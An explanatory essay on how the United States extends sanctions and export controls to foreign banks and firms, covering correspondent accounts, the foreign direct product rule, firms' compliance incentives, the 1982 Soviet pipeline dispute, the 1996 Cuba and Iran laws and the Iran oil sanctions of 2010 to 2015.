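# Secondary sanctions and extraterritorial export controls: how the United States makes other states and firms enforce its restrictions

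## How one country's law reaches firms in another

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade or finance that a state adopts to punish another state, a firm or a person, or to change the target's conduct. Export controls restrict the sale abroad of particular goods, software and technology, mostly because a buyer could put them to military use. Both ordinarily bind only people and firms under the authority of the state that adopts them, but the United States has extended both to foreigners. It threatens foreign banks and companies with the loss of their American business if they deal with a target, and it claims authority over goods that foreign firms make abroad with American technology. Such measures are extraterritorial because they apply one state's law to the conduct of foreigners outside its territory.

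Washington does this because a restriction that only some states enforce tends to redirect trade rather than stop it. If four of the five countries that make a machine tool forbid its sale to a target, the target can turn to the fifth, whose manufacturers now have fewer rivals and can charge more. Firms in the four countries lose sales, and the target still gets its machines, at a somewhat higher price. Taking over sales that another country's firms have had to give up is called backfilling. Cato Unbound's *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (2014) describes the same process across whole economies, in which sanctions leave gaps in the target's markets and firms elsewhere, seeing a profit in filling them, gather in the third states where the trade is most profitable.

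Those third states are often allies of the state that imposed the sanctions. The United Arab Emirates has been a close US military ally since 1994, yet according to the *Introduction for Busted Sanctions* it was a leading venue for sanctions-busting trade with Iran from the time the United States first sanctioned that country. Turkey, a NATO member, also undercut the sanctions on Iran. In *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies*, the political scientist Bryan Early found that close allies of the sanctioning state are generally more likely than other states to help a target evade sanctions. AI restraint, meaning agreed or imposed limits on building or using the most capable AI systems, would face the same problem if a developer could move to a country without the limits.

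### A dollar payment and the account behind it

Primary sanctions bind a country's own citizens, firms and banks, and any transaction that passes through its territory. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers them and keeps the SDN list, which names persons whose US assets it has frozen and with whom Americans may not deal. Secondary sanctions penalize foreigners whose dealings with a target have no US link. Much of their force comes from correspondent accounts, which foreign banks hold at US banks to make dollar payments.

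For example, a clothing importer in Istanbul might owe $1 million to a mill in Vietnam and ask its Turkish bank to pay. The Turkish bank deducts $1 million from the importer's balance and sends a message to the New York bank where it holds its correspondent account. The New York bank deducts $1 million from the Turkish bank's account and credits the account of the mill's Vietnamese bank. If the Vietnamese bank keeps its dollars at a different New York bank, the two American banks settle the sum between themselves. The Vietnamese bank then credits the mill. Both companies are outside the United States, but primary sanctions already cover dollar payments of this kind because they pass through accounts at American banks. If the importer had been buying Iranian steel, the New York bank would have had to stop the transfer.

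Secondary sanctions are meant to stop buyers from getting round US restrictions by paying for the steel in euros or lira. Under the Treasury's *Iranian Financial Sanctions Regulations*, a foreign bank risks penalties if it knowingly handles certain Iranian business "in any location or currency". A bank that does so may not have broken US law, according to the *Note on Secondary "CAPTA" Sanctions*, but the Treasury can still order American banks to close the Turkish bank's correspondent account. The clothing importer, who has nothing to do with Iran, could then no longer pay the mill through that bank, and other customers could no longer use it to pay dollar invoices or loans. The Turkish bank might try to keep its dollars at another foreign bank that still has a New York account, but that bank would be putting its own account at risk.

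As a less severe alternative to closing a foreign bank's account at a US bank, the Treasury may impose what the regulations call strict conditions. It can prohibit trade finance through the account, cap the sums, allow only personal remittances, or require the US bank to approve every transaction in advance. It publishes the names of the banks and the conditions. For several kinds of Iranian business, only a "significant" transaction counts, and the regulations set no general dollar threshold. Officials weigh the size and frequency of the payments, whether managers approved them or only clerks were involved, how directly the bank dealt with the Iranian party, and what Iran gained. The term "knowingly" includes cases where the bank should have known. The provisions on Iran's central bank and oil trade exempt sales of food, medicine and medical devices.

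The Treasury can put pressure on many foreign banks by cutting off a few. In November 2017 it barred US banks from holding correspondent accounts for China's Bank of Dandong, which it accused of laundering money for a trading company that served North Korea. It used an anti-money-laundering provision, but Forrer, in *Secondary Economic Sanctions*, counts the case as a secondary-sanctions tactic in which Washington punished a small bank to frighten larger ones. A Treasury official told Congress that banks in China or elsewhere that still processed North Korean payments "should take heed".

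### Foreign goods made with American technology

Export controls work through goods instead of bank accounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs them under the Export Administration Regulations. American goods stay under these regulations wherever they go, so a French dealer who resells an American laser to a third country may need a US licence. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out when the rules also cover foreign-made goods.

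One route is the de minimis rule, which covers foreign-made goods when their controlled US content exceeds a set share of their value. The limit is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few embargoed ones, such as Iran and Cuba. Some sensitive content brings a foreign product under US rules at any percentage, such as certain American military parts in a product going to a country under a US arms embargo. Only content that would itself need a licence for that destination counts, so under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for De Minimis Rules*, exporters classify the American parts before adding up their value.

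Suppose a Swiss instrument worth $100,000 contains $18,000 of controlled American parts. The maker can sell it to India without US permission, since 18% is below the de minimis rule's 25% limit, but not to Iran. By replacing $10,000 of those parts with Japanese ones, the maker can reduce the American share to 8%, which is low enough that the rule's ordinary limits no longer stop either sale.

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) takes away much of that freedom. It requires a US licence for certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. Whether the rule applies depends on how a firm made the item, what the item is, and where or to whom it is going.

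An item meets the manufacturing test if it is the immediate product of specified US technology or software. It also meets the test if it comes from a plant that is itself a product of such technology, or from a plant with a "major component" that is. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one inspection machine built from the specified US technology can be enough for everything that passes through it to meet the test. The other two tests vary considerably between versions of the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lists twelve versions, four of which show the range.

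| Version | How the item is made | What the item is | Where or to whom it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | With US technology sensitive enough to require a written assurance from the recipient | Items under national security controls | Certain country groups, which include China and Russia |
| Entity List, footnote 1 | With specified US electronics, computing or telecoms technology | Any item | Firms whose listing carries that footnote, or products they make, buy or order |
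| Russia and Belarus | With any US technology or software on the control list | Anything on the control list or two supplementary lists | Russia, Belarus and occupied Crimea |
| Advanced computing | With specified US electronics, computing or telecoms technology | Advanced chips and the computers that contain them | Anywhere in the world |

The Entity List is the BIS list of foreign parties that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. BIS created its first footnote version of the FDPR in 2020 against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. That version dropped the product test, so the rule can cover an ordinary component with no military use because of who is buying it. The advanced computing version instead dropped the limit on destination. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that BIS kept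 that worldwide scope when it revised its chip rules in November 2026.

An item covered by the rule does not always need a licence. An advanced chip shipped from Taiwan to a French company can be subject to BIS's authority and still ship without a licence, because the licence requirement depends separately on the item, the destination, the user and the use. The rule's broad scope lets BIS impose a licence requirement for a new country or buyer without having to establish jurisdiction again.

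Both tools depend on a chokepoint, an input or service that a target needs and that few suppliers control. Dollar clearing is one, and the software and machines for making advanced chips are another. For chips, the FDPR is far more effective than the de minimis rule because a manufacturer can replace an American part much sooner than it can rebuild a factory without American tools.

### Who decides, and who gets excused

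Congress grants the powers and sometimes requires their use. The Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act of 2010 (CISADA), the law behind the Iranian bank rules, did both. The U.S. Treasury (2011) explained that, under OFAC's regulations, the Secretary *will* close or restrict the account of a bank found to have done the listed business. The basic statute for export controls, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises BIS to list foreign persons and uses that it considers a threat. It also lets BIS change the rules without prior public comment, a power that BIS invoked in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Congress can also set the reach of the FDPR itself, as it did for Iran in a law that took effect on 23 July 2024. BIS then rewrote its rules to match in the *Iran Foreign Direct Product Rule*.

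The agency that issues a rule may not have written it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the November 2026 chip rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule itself, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), threatens countries as well as firms. In it, the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider import restrictions or new licence requirements against them.

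Officials can relax these restrictions through licences and waivers. A licence permits a transaction that the rules would otherwise forbid. BIS decides each application under review policies that range from case-by-case judgement to a presumption of refusal. OFAC issues general licences, which cover whole classes of business, as well as individual ones. A waiver exempts a particular person or country but leaves the prohibition or threat in place. In May 2021, for example, the Biden administration sanctioned 16 Russian persons and entities over the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline to Germany but waived sanctions on the main company and its German chief executive to protect relations with allies.

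The Iranian oil rules contain a more elaborate exception that runs for 180 days at a time. Banks in a country that buys Iranian crude keep their US accounts if the Secretary of State reports that the country has significantly reduced its purchases. Even then, the money owed to Iran must stay in an account in the buying country, where Iran can spend it on that country's goods or on food and medicine. The exception gives a government a reason to cut its purchases gradually and lets Washington bargain over each renewal.

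### The firm's choice

A foreign firm that could profit from a banned trade has a calculation to make. Let *p* be the chance that Washington punishes it for the trade, *L* the loss it would then suffer, *B* the profit from the trade, and *H* the expected penalty at home for complying with American demands. The firm complies when

*p* × *L* > *B* + *H*

*H* is often zero. It is positive where a government has a blocking statute, which forbids firms from complying with another state's extraterritorial measures, or where officials can informally punish firms that disobey them.

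In an invented example, a large bank would lose $800 million if its correspondent accounts closed. Over the same period, it could earn $6 million from Iranian payments, and it puts the expected penalty at home for refusing them at $2 million. If it thinks the chance of American punishment is 5%, its expected loss is $40 million from handling the payments and $8 million from refusing them, so it complies with the American sanctions. It would comply at any chance above 1%. At 5%, its home government would have to raise the expected domestic penalty from $2 million to more than $34 million to keep it serving Iran.

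A small refinery that buys discounted Iranian crude, sells its fuel at home and has no dollar business would lose $20 million if punished, mainly through trouble with foreign suppliers. The discount is worth $60 million, and *H* is again $2 million. At a 50% chance of punishment, the left side is $10 million and the right side is $62 million. Even certain punishment would cost only $20 million, so extra enforcement against the refinery itself will not make it stop buying. Washington has to raise *L* by putting pressure on a business the refinery depends on. If the refinery's bank would drop it to protect the bank's own dollar accounts, and this would cost the refinery $300 million, then a 50% chance of punishment means an expected loss of $150 million. That is more than $62 million, so the refinery stops buying.

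*L* is usually easier to estimate than *p*, and Washington has treated similar cases differently. In September 2018 it sanctioned a Chinese military procurement body for buying Russian fighter aircraft and equipment for the S-400 air-defence system. Turkey, a NATO ally, took delivery of the S-400 in 2019, but Washington did not impose equivalent sanctions until December 2020. Samantha Sultoon and Justine Walker, in the Atlantic Council's *Secondary Sanctions' Implications and the Transatlantic Relationship* (2019), described how the contrast confused staff who advise companies on compliance. The odds of punishment have also differed between Americans and foreigners. Two years into the first Trump administration, Early and Preble found that OFAC was more lenient with violators overall than under earlier presidents, but stricter with foreign ones.

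A bank that cannot estimate *p* precisely and faces an enormous *L* will refuse lawful business too. Suppose the bank above could earn $500,000 on payments for medicine, which the rules allow, but sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that the Treasury will mistake them for prohibited payments. The expected loss is $800,000, so the bank declines. This refusal of lawful business for fear of sanctions is called overcompliance. A written exemption does little to prevent it unless the bank also believes that the chance of a mistake is close to zero.

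### The dispute over jurisdiction

International law recognises a limited set of grounds on which a state may regulate conduct, including that the conduct takes place on its territory, has substantial effects there, or is carried out by its own nationals. The protective principle also covers a narrow class of acts by foreigners abroad against the state's security, such as espionage or counterfeiting its currency. A Turkish bank's lira payment for Iranian steel does not fit easily under any of these grounds. European governments have made this objection for decades, and it is serious because the payment may be entirely legal where it takes place.

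The United States replies that it regulates only its own side of the relationship. It tells American banks whom they may serve, and the foreign bank remains free to do business with Iran. Forrer accepts this reasoning and considers a nation clearly entitled to deny access to its domestic markets. He reserves the word "extraterritorial" for measures that try to make firms abroad obey US policy directly. The Atlantic Council brief also accepts the right to exclude actors from the US financial system, but observes that the United States thereby penalises dealings it has no jurisdiction to make illegal. Critics judge the exclusion by its purpose, which is to control a transaction between two foreigners, and they doubt that a bank has a free choice when one option would ruin it. Defenders have the stronger argument if the exclusion is judged by its form, because no general rule obliges a state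 to open its banks to everyone.

The FDPR is harder to defend in this way. BIS asserts authority over the finished item as well as withholding future technology from the foreign manufacturer, so a seller who ships that item without a required licence has broken US law and may be fined. The defence is that the technology left the United States with conditions attached and that security justifies them. The protective principle gives this argument some support when the item is a missile component, but the argument is weaker when the item is an office laptop and the only American link is a machine in the factory that made one of its chips.

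Trade law leaves a similar opening, because the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade forbids most export restrictions but lets a state take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel, ruling on Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit, held that states generally define those interests for themselves but must do so in good faith and may not present commercial aims as security interests. A government will find it harder to show good faith if it offers to drop a security control in return for economic concessions. Still, no foreign government has a court where it could readily win an order against the United States and have it enforced, and the practical outcome depends on firms' own calculations.

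### Evidence from many sanctions episodes

In *Busted Sanctions*, Early studied more than 60 years of US sanctions and concluded that they failed mainly because other states helped the target with aid or trade. Most other studies had found that such states made little difference. *Why Black Knights Only Break Sanctions When Traders Join In* attributes this finding to crude measurement. Nearly all researchers had relied on a yes-or-no indicator from a 1990 dataset, which stayed the same throughout a sanctions episode and did not record how much trade got through, or when.

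Forrer found an overwhelming consensus among scholars that secondary sanctions do not work, but every study he cites for it appeared in 2010 or earlier. The scholars' reasons were that the losses are rarely large enough to change a country's policy and that the measures antagonise allies. *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, dates the first significant American use of secondary sanctions to 2010. The scholars were therefore mostly judging measures that the United States had threatened far more than it had used, and before it had turned seriously to foreign banks.

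Later work on trade flows is more favourable. In *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences*, Peterson studied trade between pairs of countries since the end of the Cold War in dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military purposes. Third states exported less of these goods to a target when US sanctions stigmatised the target and made plain that such exports would undercut US policy. *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior* (Early and Peterson, 2024) tests the effect of enforcement most directly. Using data from 2003 to 2015, Early and Peterson found that more frequent and more severe US penalties were associated with significantly less trade between third states and sanctioned ones. This held even where the penalised firm belonged to neither of the two trading countries, which suggests that exporters respond to US penalties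 on firms from other countries.

These correlations have other possible explanations. In years when the Treasury issues more fines, American diplomats may also be pressing governments harder in private, which could account for part of the fall. Recorded trade can also shrink because smugglers have relabelled the cargo. However, if penalties rise because violations are rising, the figures will understate the effect of enforcement.

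A more basic problem is that a successful threat produces no penalty to count. CNAS found 25 uses of secondary sanctions before the first Trump administration, then two in 2018, 13 in 2019 and 78 in 2020. Very few fell on European companies, because those companies had complied. Counting penalties would therefore make Europe look barely affected, even though European banks were turning away Iranian business that their own governments wanted them to accept. The recorded penalties fall disproportionately on firms like the small refinery, which had little to lose and carried on trading. Judging the threat by how those firms behaved after punishment would badly underestimate its effect.

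## The Soviet gas pipeline in 1982 and the Cuba and Iran laws of 1996

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a 4,650-kilometre pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. West Germany, France and Italy wanted the gas so they could buy less Middle Eastern oil, and European companies held about $1.5 billion in contracts for the compressor stations that push gas along the line. According to the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982), the project would earn Moscow about $5 billion a year by the early 1990s. President Ronald Reagan opposed the pipeline. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, he blamed Moscow and banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union.

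The ban exploited a chokepoint in the supply of rotors, the spinning cores of gas turbines. Firms in Britain, West Germany and Italy were building the pipeline's large turbines under licence from General Electric (GE), but they bought the rotors from GE. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that only one of GE's European licensees, the French company Alsthom-Atlantique, was equipped to make rotors. About 20 of the 120 rotor sets due from GE had already reached Europe, and the Soviets had ordered 40 more from Alsthom.

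Under the December rules, foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies could keep selling if their equipment contained no American parts or materials and did not use American technology exported after August 1978. The State Department at first opposed closing this gap. In February 1982 the department was still asking the allies to adopt similar measures, according to *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (1982), a paper in the CIA's archive. At the Versailles summit in June, the allies agreed only to be prudent in their trade with the Soviet bloc, and President François Mitterrand denied almost immediately that this would change French lending. Reagan then extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries and licensees from 22 June.

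### The American order and the European counter-orders

The legal basis was the Export Administration Act of 1979, which let the president restrict exports "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" for reasons of foreign policy. Congress had not defined the phrase. The new rules applied it to any company that Americans owned or controlled, wherever it was incorporated. They also covered equipment that foreign firms made from American technical data if an American licensor was receiving royalties, if the foreign firm had agreed by contract to follow US export rules, or if the US government had required a written assurance when the data was exported. Like the foreign direct product rule, these tests extended US controls to foreign products made with American technology. The rules applied even to contracts that firms had already signed.

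The European Community (1982), the forerunner of the EU, protested in August that the rules were unlawful. It argued that a company's nationality depends on its place of incorporation and registered office, and that goods and technology have no nationality. It also argued that Washington could not rely on the protective principle, because it had adopted the rules under the foreign-policy section of the act and not the national-security section. The Community noted that the same act restricted American companies from joining other countries' boycotts. The administration replied that the deciding factor was who actually controlled a company. In *Dresser Industries*, a law-journal note on the dispute, Appleton (1984) observed that the International Court of Justice had stressed the place of incorporation without making it the only test, which left both sides with an argument.

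France ordered its companies to honour their Soviet contracts. Britain did the same under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which Parliament had passed mainly to shield British firms from American antitrust law. Italy announced that Italian contracts would stand, and West Germany said it could not stop its turbine maker from delivering.

On 26 August 1982 Dresser France, the French subsidiary of a Texas company, shipped three compressors to the Soviet port of Riga. Two hours after the ship left, the US Commerce Department applied for an order cutting the company off from all American exports, and a hearing commissioner granted it the same day. The department imposed a similar order on Creusot-Loire, the nationalised French contractor that was buying the compressors. Twelve days after the first order, it narrowed Dresser's penalty to oil and gas equipment and data. It applied the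 same narrower penalty to the other firms it penalised in September and October, which were Nuovo Pignone in Italy, John Brown in Britain, and AEG-Kanis and Mannesmann in West Germany.

Dresser France told an American court that its employees faced civil and criminal penalties if they disobeyed the French order. The order had raised *H*, the firm's expected penalty at home for complying with Washington. The Reagan administration countered that the company had encouraged Paris to issue the order, presumably to get a legal excuse for making the sale. The court refused to suspend the American penalty but did not rule on whether the United States had jurisdiction.

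In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*, the District Court in The Hague ordered Sensor, a Dutch company under American ownership, to deliver equipment that a French customer had ordered for the Soviet Union. Sensor had cited the American embargo as its reason for refusing, but the court rejected this excuse on 17 September 1982. It treated Sensor as Dutch because the company was incorporated in the Netherlands. It also held, as Appleton reports, that the protective principle could justify American control of such subsidiaries only where national security or creditworthiness was at stake. Sensor had been willing to obey Washington until its customer sued, so at least some of the European defiance was compelled at home.

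On 13 November 1982, 11 weeks after Dresser's shipment, Reagan lifted both the June extension and the December ban, ending the penalties on the European firms. He announced that the allies had agreed to study energy purchases, export credits and strategic controls, and to sign no new Soviet gas contracts in the meantime. The French government denied making any such bargain, though it later joined the studies. The pause on contracts was a small sacrifice for the Europeans because their demand for Siberian gas had already fallen, according to *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress.

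### The cost, and the effect on the pipeline

American officials estimated that the controls would cost US firms $300 million to $600 million in exports over three years. Keeping the June extension could have cost foreign subsidiaries and licensees as much as $1.6 billion more. The damage to the American manufacturer Caterpillar outlasted the ban. Before President Jimmy Carter first controlled oil and gas equipment in 1978, Caterpillar had 85% of the Soviet market for pipelaying machines, and Komatsu, a rival from Japan, a US ally, had 15%. By 1983, Caterpillar said, the shares had reversed. Komatsu had taken over a $90 million contract that Caterpillar lost because of the controls, and in March 1983 it announced an order for 500 more machines worth $210 million.

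Forecasts of the delay to the pipeline varied. *Comments on Scope of Sanctions Involving Oil and Gas Equipment Exports*, an official document in the CIA's archive, forecast that compressor deliveries would run one to two years past the planned completion date of 1985. In its August 1982 assessment, the CIA expected the new line to approach full volume about a year late, but thought the first gas could still reach Europe on schedule in late 1984 because existing pipelines had at least 6 billion cubic metres of spare capacity a year. The Soviets could also start the new line with only some of its compressors, since gas flow falls more slowly than compressor power.

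Crews finished laying the pipe in 1984 and the line opened in 1985, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Gazprom's Yamal-Europe gas pipeline project nears start-up*. Because Washington withdrew the extended ban after five months, these dates cannot show what a lasting ban would have done. The Office of Technology Assessment also found it very hard to separate the embargo's effects from the usual delays in large Soviet projects. Moscow may have spent money to avoid some of the delay, as Time's *East-West* reported that construction workers could earn bonuses of up to six months' pay for fast work. A delay of some months is plausible, but it would have done little harm to Soviet gas sales while the older pipelines had spare capacity.

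The embargo also gave Moscow a reason to make its own equipment, as an earlier one had. Appleton notes that the Soviet Union made no 40-inch steel pipe in 1961 but was producing 600,000 tons a year by 1965, two years after an American-led embargo on large pipe.

### Two laws against foreign investors

In 1996 the pressure came from Congress. After Cuban fighter jets shot down two small planes belonging to an exile group that February, President Bill Clinton signed the Helms-Burton Act. Title III of the act lets Americans sue foreign companies that "traffic" in property the Cuban government confiscated from them, for example by running a hotel on seized land. Title IV bars the executives of such companies, and their families, from entering the United States.

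The U.S. Congress' *Iran and Libya Sanctions Act of 1996* (1996) followed in August. It punished foreign investments that directly and significantly helped either country develop its petroleum resources, as well as certain exports that improved Libya's weapons, aviation or oil industry. The threshold for an investment in Iran was initially $40 million and later $20 million. The president had to impose at least two of six penalties, none of which closed a foreign bank's correspondent account. The penalties included refusing export licences, restricting the firm's sales to the United States, barring it from federal contracts and limiting its loans from American banks to $10 million a year.

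Some companies complied with the Cuban law. Cemex, a Mexican cement maker with a large American business, left Cuba within months, and the Italian telephone group STET paid the American company ITT for the use of confiscated property. Sherritt, a Canadian mining company, stayed in Cuba even after the State Department barred its executives. Clinton suspended the right to sue under Title III before anyone could use it, and he and his successors kept renewing the suspension until 2019.

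### The European blocking statute

The EU responded in November 1996 with a blocking statute, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996). Its annex lists the American laws it counters, including Helms-Burton and the Iran and Libya act. Article 2 requires companies to tell the European Commission if those laws affect their interests, and Article 3 protects the confidential information they supply. Article 4 forbids recognizing or enforcing foreign judgments and administrative decisions that give effect to the listed laws. An American who won a Helms-Burton case in Miami therefore could not use the judgment to collect from a Spanish hotel company's property in Spain, although the company's American property would still be at risk.

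Article 5 bans compliance, whether by action or deliberate omission. A company breaks the regulation if it leaves Cuba because of Helms-Burton, but not if it leaves because its hotel is losing money. Enforcers therefore have to prove a motive, and a company can usually find a commercial reason for leaving. The article also lets the Commission authorise compliance if refusal would seriously damage the interests of the company or the Community. This weakens the ban where American pressure is greatest, because the companies with the most to lose in the United States have the best case for permission to comply.

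Article 6 of *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* lets a European company recover its losses and legal costs from whoever caused them, and allows courts to seize and sell that party's assets. If a Spanish hotel company pays $10 million after losing a Helms-Burton case in Miami, it can sue the American claimant in Madrid for the same sum and collect from the claimant's European property. The remedy helps much less against penalties imposed by the US government, since sovereign immunity generally protects official acts from foreign courts. The regulation leaves member states to set the penalties for companies that comply with the US laws, so the size of *H* depended on national governments' willingness to prosecute their own firms.

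The EU also challenged Helms-Burton at the World Trade Organization, which set up a panel in November 1996. Washington said the dispute concerned national security and refused to take part. A ruling was risky for both sides, because the United States might have defied the organisation if it lost, and an American win would have widened the security exception for every other member. In April 1997 the EU suspended the case while the two sides negotiated, and the panel's authority lapsed a year later.

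### The waiver for Total

During these talks, the French oil company Total, Russia's Gazprom and Malaysia's Petronas agreed to develop Iran's South Pars gas field under a contract worth more than $2 billion. Total held 40% and the others 30% each. The law firm Akin Gump described the contract as a critical test of the 1996 laws. In a White House briefing published by the American Presidency Project, an official said that Washington had made every effort to break up the deal and that Clinton had written to the French president, Jacques Chirac, but the companies went ahead.

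On 18 May 1998 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright found that the investment fell under the Iran and Libya act but waived the penalties on all three firms. The State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State Iran and Libya Sanctions Act (ILSA)* justified the waiver on grounds of national interest and cited greater cooperation from other governments. A White House fact sheet, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Waiver of Sanctions Under Iran and Libya Sanctions Act* (1998), listed European and Russian help in countering Iran's weapons programmes and its support for terrorism. Albright said she expected to grant waivers for similar European investments.

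On Cuba, the EU agreed to discourage investment in illegally confiscated property, and Clinton agreed to ask Congress for the power to waive the Title IV visa bans. Congress never granted it. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Waives Sanctions on Iran Gas Deal* reported that the Republican senators behind the Iran law disapproved of the waiver, and a critic at a House International Relations Committee hearing called the arrangement in effect a blanket waiver. The EU and Washington also disagreed about its terms. The EU said that the law would not apply to pipeline projects, but Washington had insisted a week earlier that it would.

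### Allied unity and the size of the threat

Washington backed down in these disputes partly because its allies resisted together. That is the usual explanation, but the firms' behaviour suggests that weak penalties also mattered. In 1982 AEG-Kanis and Mannesmann shipped turbines although Bonn, unlike Paris and London, had not ordered anyone to deliver. They faced little or no legal penalty at home for refusing, but judged the Soviet business worth more than the American goods they might lose. In 1998 Washington also spared Gazprom and Petronas, which the European blocking statute did not protect. Total had less to lose after selling its North American refining business in 1997. Cemex, which had a large American business, left Cuba even though the Mexican government strongly opposed Helms-Burton.

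Reagan also faced opposition at home, where business groups attacked the pipeline controls and members of the House introduced a bill to repeal the June extension. Domestic pressure therefore partly explains his retreat.

United allies lower *p*, the chance of punishment, because Washington has to expect retaliation, and their counter-orders raise *H*. The form of the penalty determines *L*, the firm's loss if Washington punishes it. Suppose a firm would lose $50 million by abandoning a contract, including the penalty at home. If American punishment would cost the firm $100 million, allied pressure only has to bring the chance of punishment below 50% for the firm to carry on. If punishment would cost it $5 billion, the chance has to fall below 1%.

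In both disputes the losses were nearer the lower figure. American banks already handled the world's dollar payments in 1982 and 1998, but Washington did not threaten to cut off the banks that served the turbine makers or Total. If it had, a state-owned company such as Creusot-Loire might still have delivered, with the French government covering its losses, and Washington might have hesitated to damage large allied banks. Defying Washington would have been much harder for private companies with American business, as it was after 2018, when the same blocking statute failed to keep large European firms in Iran.

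## Iran's banks and oil buyers, 2010 to 2015

With CISADA, the Iran sanctions act of July 2010, Congress threatened foreign banks, which Washington had left alone in the disputes over the Soviet pipeline and Total's gas contract. A foreign bank could lose its US correspondent account if it served the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force with large commercial interests, or Iranian banks that the Treasury had listed for supporting weapons programmes or terrorism.

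Treasury officials had been urging banks to leave Iran since 2006. Moarefy (2016), in *Partially Unwinding Sanctions*, recounts a meeting at which Stuart Levey, the under secretary who led the campaign, asked the head of a German bank whether he knew what Iran was doing with its accounts there. Levey then showed him a file of suspect transactions, and the bank began closing Iranian accounts. By the end of 2008 more than 80 banks had cut back their Iranian business. That November the Treasury also withdrew an exemption that had let American banks clear dollar payments for Iranian customers when the sending and receiving banks were both foreign and non-Iranian. CISADA later put foreign banks at risk for Iranian business in any currency, not only for dollar payments.

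The Treasury used American banks to find out which foreign banks still served Iran. Under an October 2011 rule from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, an American bank had to ask a foreign account holder, at FinCEN's request, whether it kept an account for a listed Iranian bank or had moved money for one in the past 90 days. The American bank then had to report the answer. According to OFAC's *Iran Sanctions*, officials generally contacted a foreign bank before making a finding against it, which gave the bank time to drop the client. OFAC also reported that the Treasury had briefed more than 120 banks and regulators in over 60 countries, and that the overwhelming majority changed their practices. The Treasury was judging its own campaign, but it went on to impose the CISADA penalty on only two banks.

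### Exceptions for countries that bought less oil

CISADA did not cover ordinary dealings with Iran's central bank, through which foreign buyers paid for oil. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner warned against sanctioning the central bank, but the Senate voted 100 to 0 to do so (Clawson 2015, *Will the Obama Administration Implement the Stringent Sanctions*). President Barack Obama signed the sanctions into law on 31 December 2011 as section 1245 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2012.

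Under the U.S. Code, a foreign bank risked losing its US account if it knowingly handled a significant transaction with Iran's central bank. This applied to oil payments from 28 June 2012, but only if the president found every 180 days that other countries could supply enough oil for Iran's customers to switch. Banks were exempt for 180 days if their country was buying significantly less Iranian crude. To renew the exemption, the country had to reduce its purchases again or stop them entirely. The law set no percentage and required only a reduction "toward a complete cessation".

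No bank could qualify for the exception on its own. Japanese banks' access to dollars now depended partly on how much Iranian crude Japanese refiners bought, so they all had a reason to want the refiners to buy less.

Japan bought 315,000 barrels of Iranian crude a day in 2011, according to *Under sanctions, Iran's crude oil exports have nearly halved in three years* (U.S. Energy Information Administration, 2015). On 20 March 2012, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton granted Japan and ten EU states the first exceptions from the sanctions (*Statement by Secretary Clinton on Significant Reductions of Iranian Crude Oil Purchases*, 2012). Japan then made deeper cuts, even though it was burning more diesel fuel after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, and Clinton renewed its exception in September (Insurance Journal, 2012). Her successor, John Kerry, renewed it in March 2013, citing additional reductions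 (*Regarding Significant Reductions of Iranian Crude Oil Purchases*, 2013), and again that September.

Repeated small cuts add up quickly. If Japan had cut its purchases by a hypothetical 15% before each of those four decisions, its purchases would have fallen by roughly half, from 315,000 barrels a day to about 164,000.

China, Iran's largest customer at 550,000 barrels a day, received its exception on the day the oil penalties took effect. Officials justified the decision in the White House's *Background Press Briefing Via Teleconference on Iran Sanctions* (2012) by citing a 25% fall in Chinese imports of Iranian crude between January and May. A reporter asked how much of the fall came from a pricing dispute between China and Iran. One official would not speculate, and another said China had acted for its own commercial and energy-security reasons. The United States may therefore have rewarded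 a reduction it did not cause. It gave exceptions to all of Iran's major buyers in 2012, so it never had to decide whether to cut off a large Asian bank over oil.

Officials also wanted the cuts to be gradual, because a sudden loss of Iranian oil would have raised the world price and given Iran more money for each barrel it still sold. The Congressional Research Service (2012) noted that Saudi Arabia, a rival of Iran with spare capacity, was willing to supply the buyers that switched. Iraq, Kuwait, Nigeria and Angola also gained sales. In the pipeline dispute, Komatsu had weakened the American embargo by taking over Caterpillar's sales. In Iran's case, competitors' self-interest helped Washington, because the sanctions were driving away Iran's customers rather than its suppliers.

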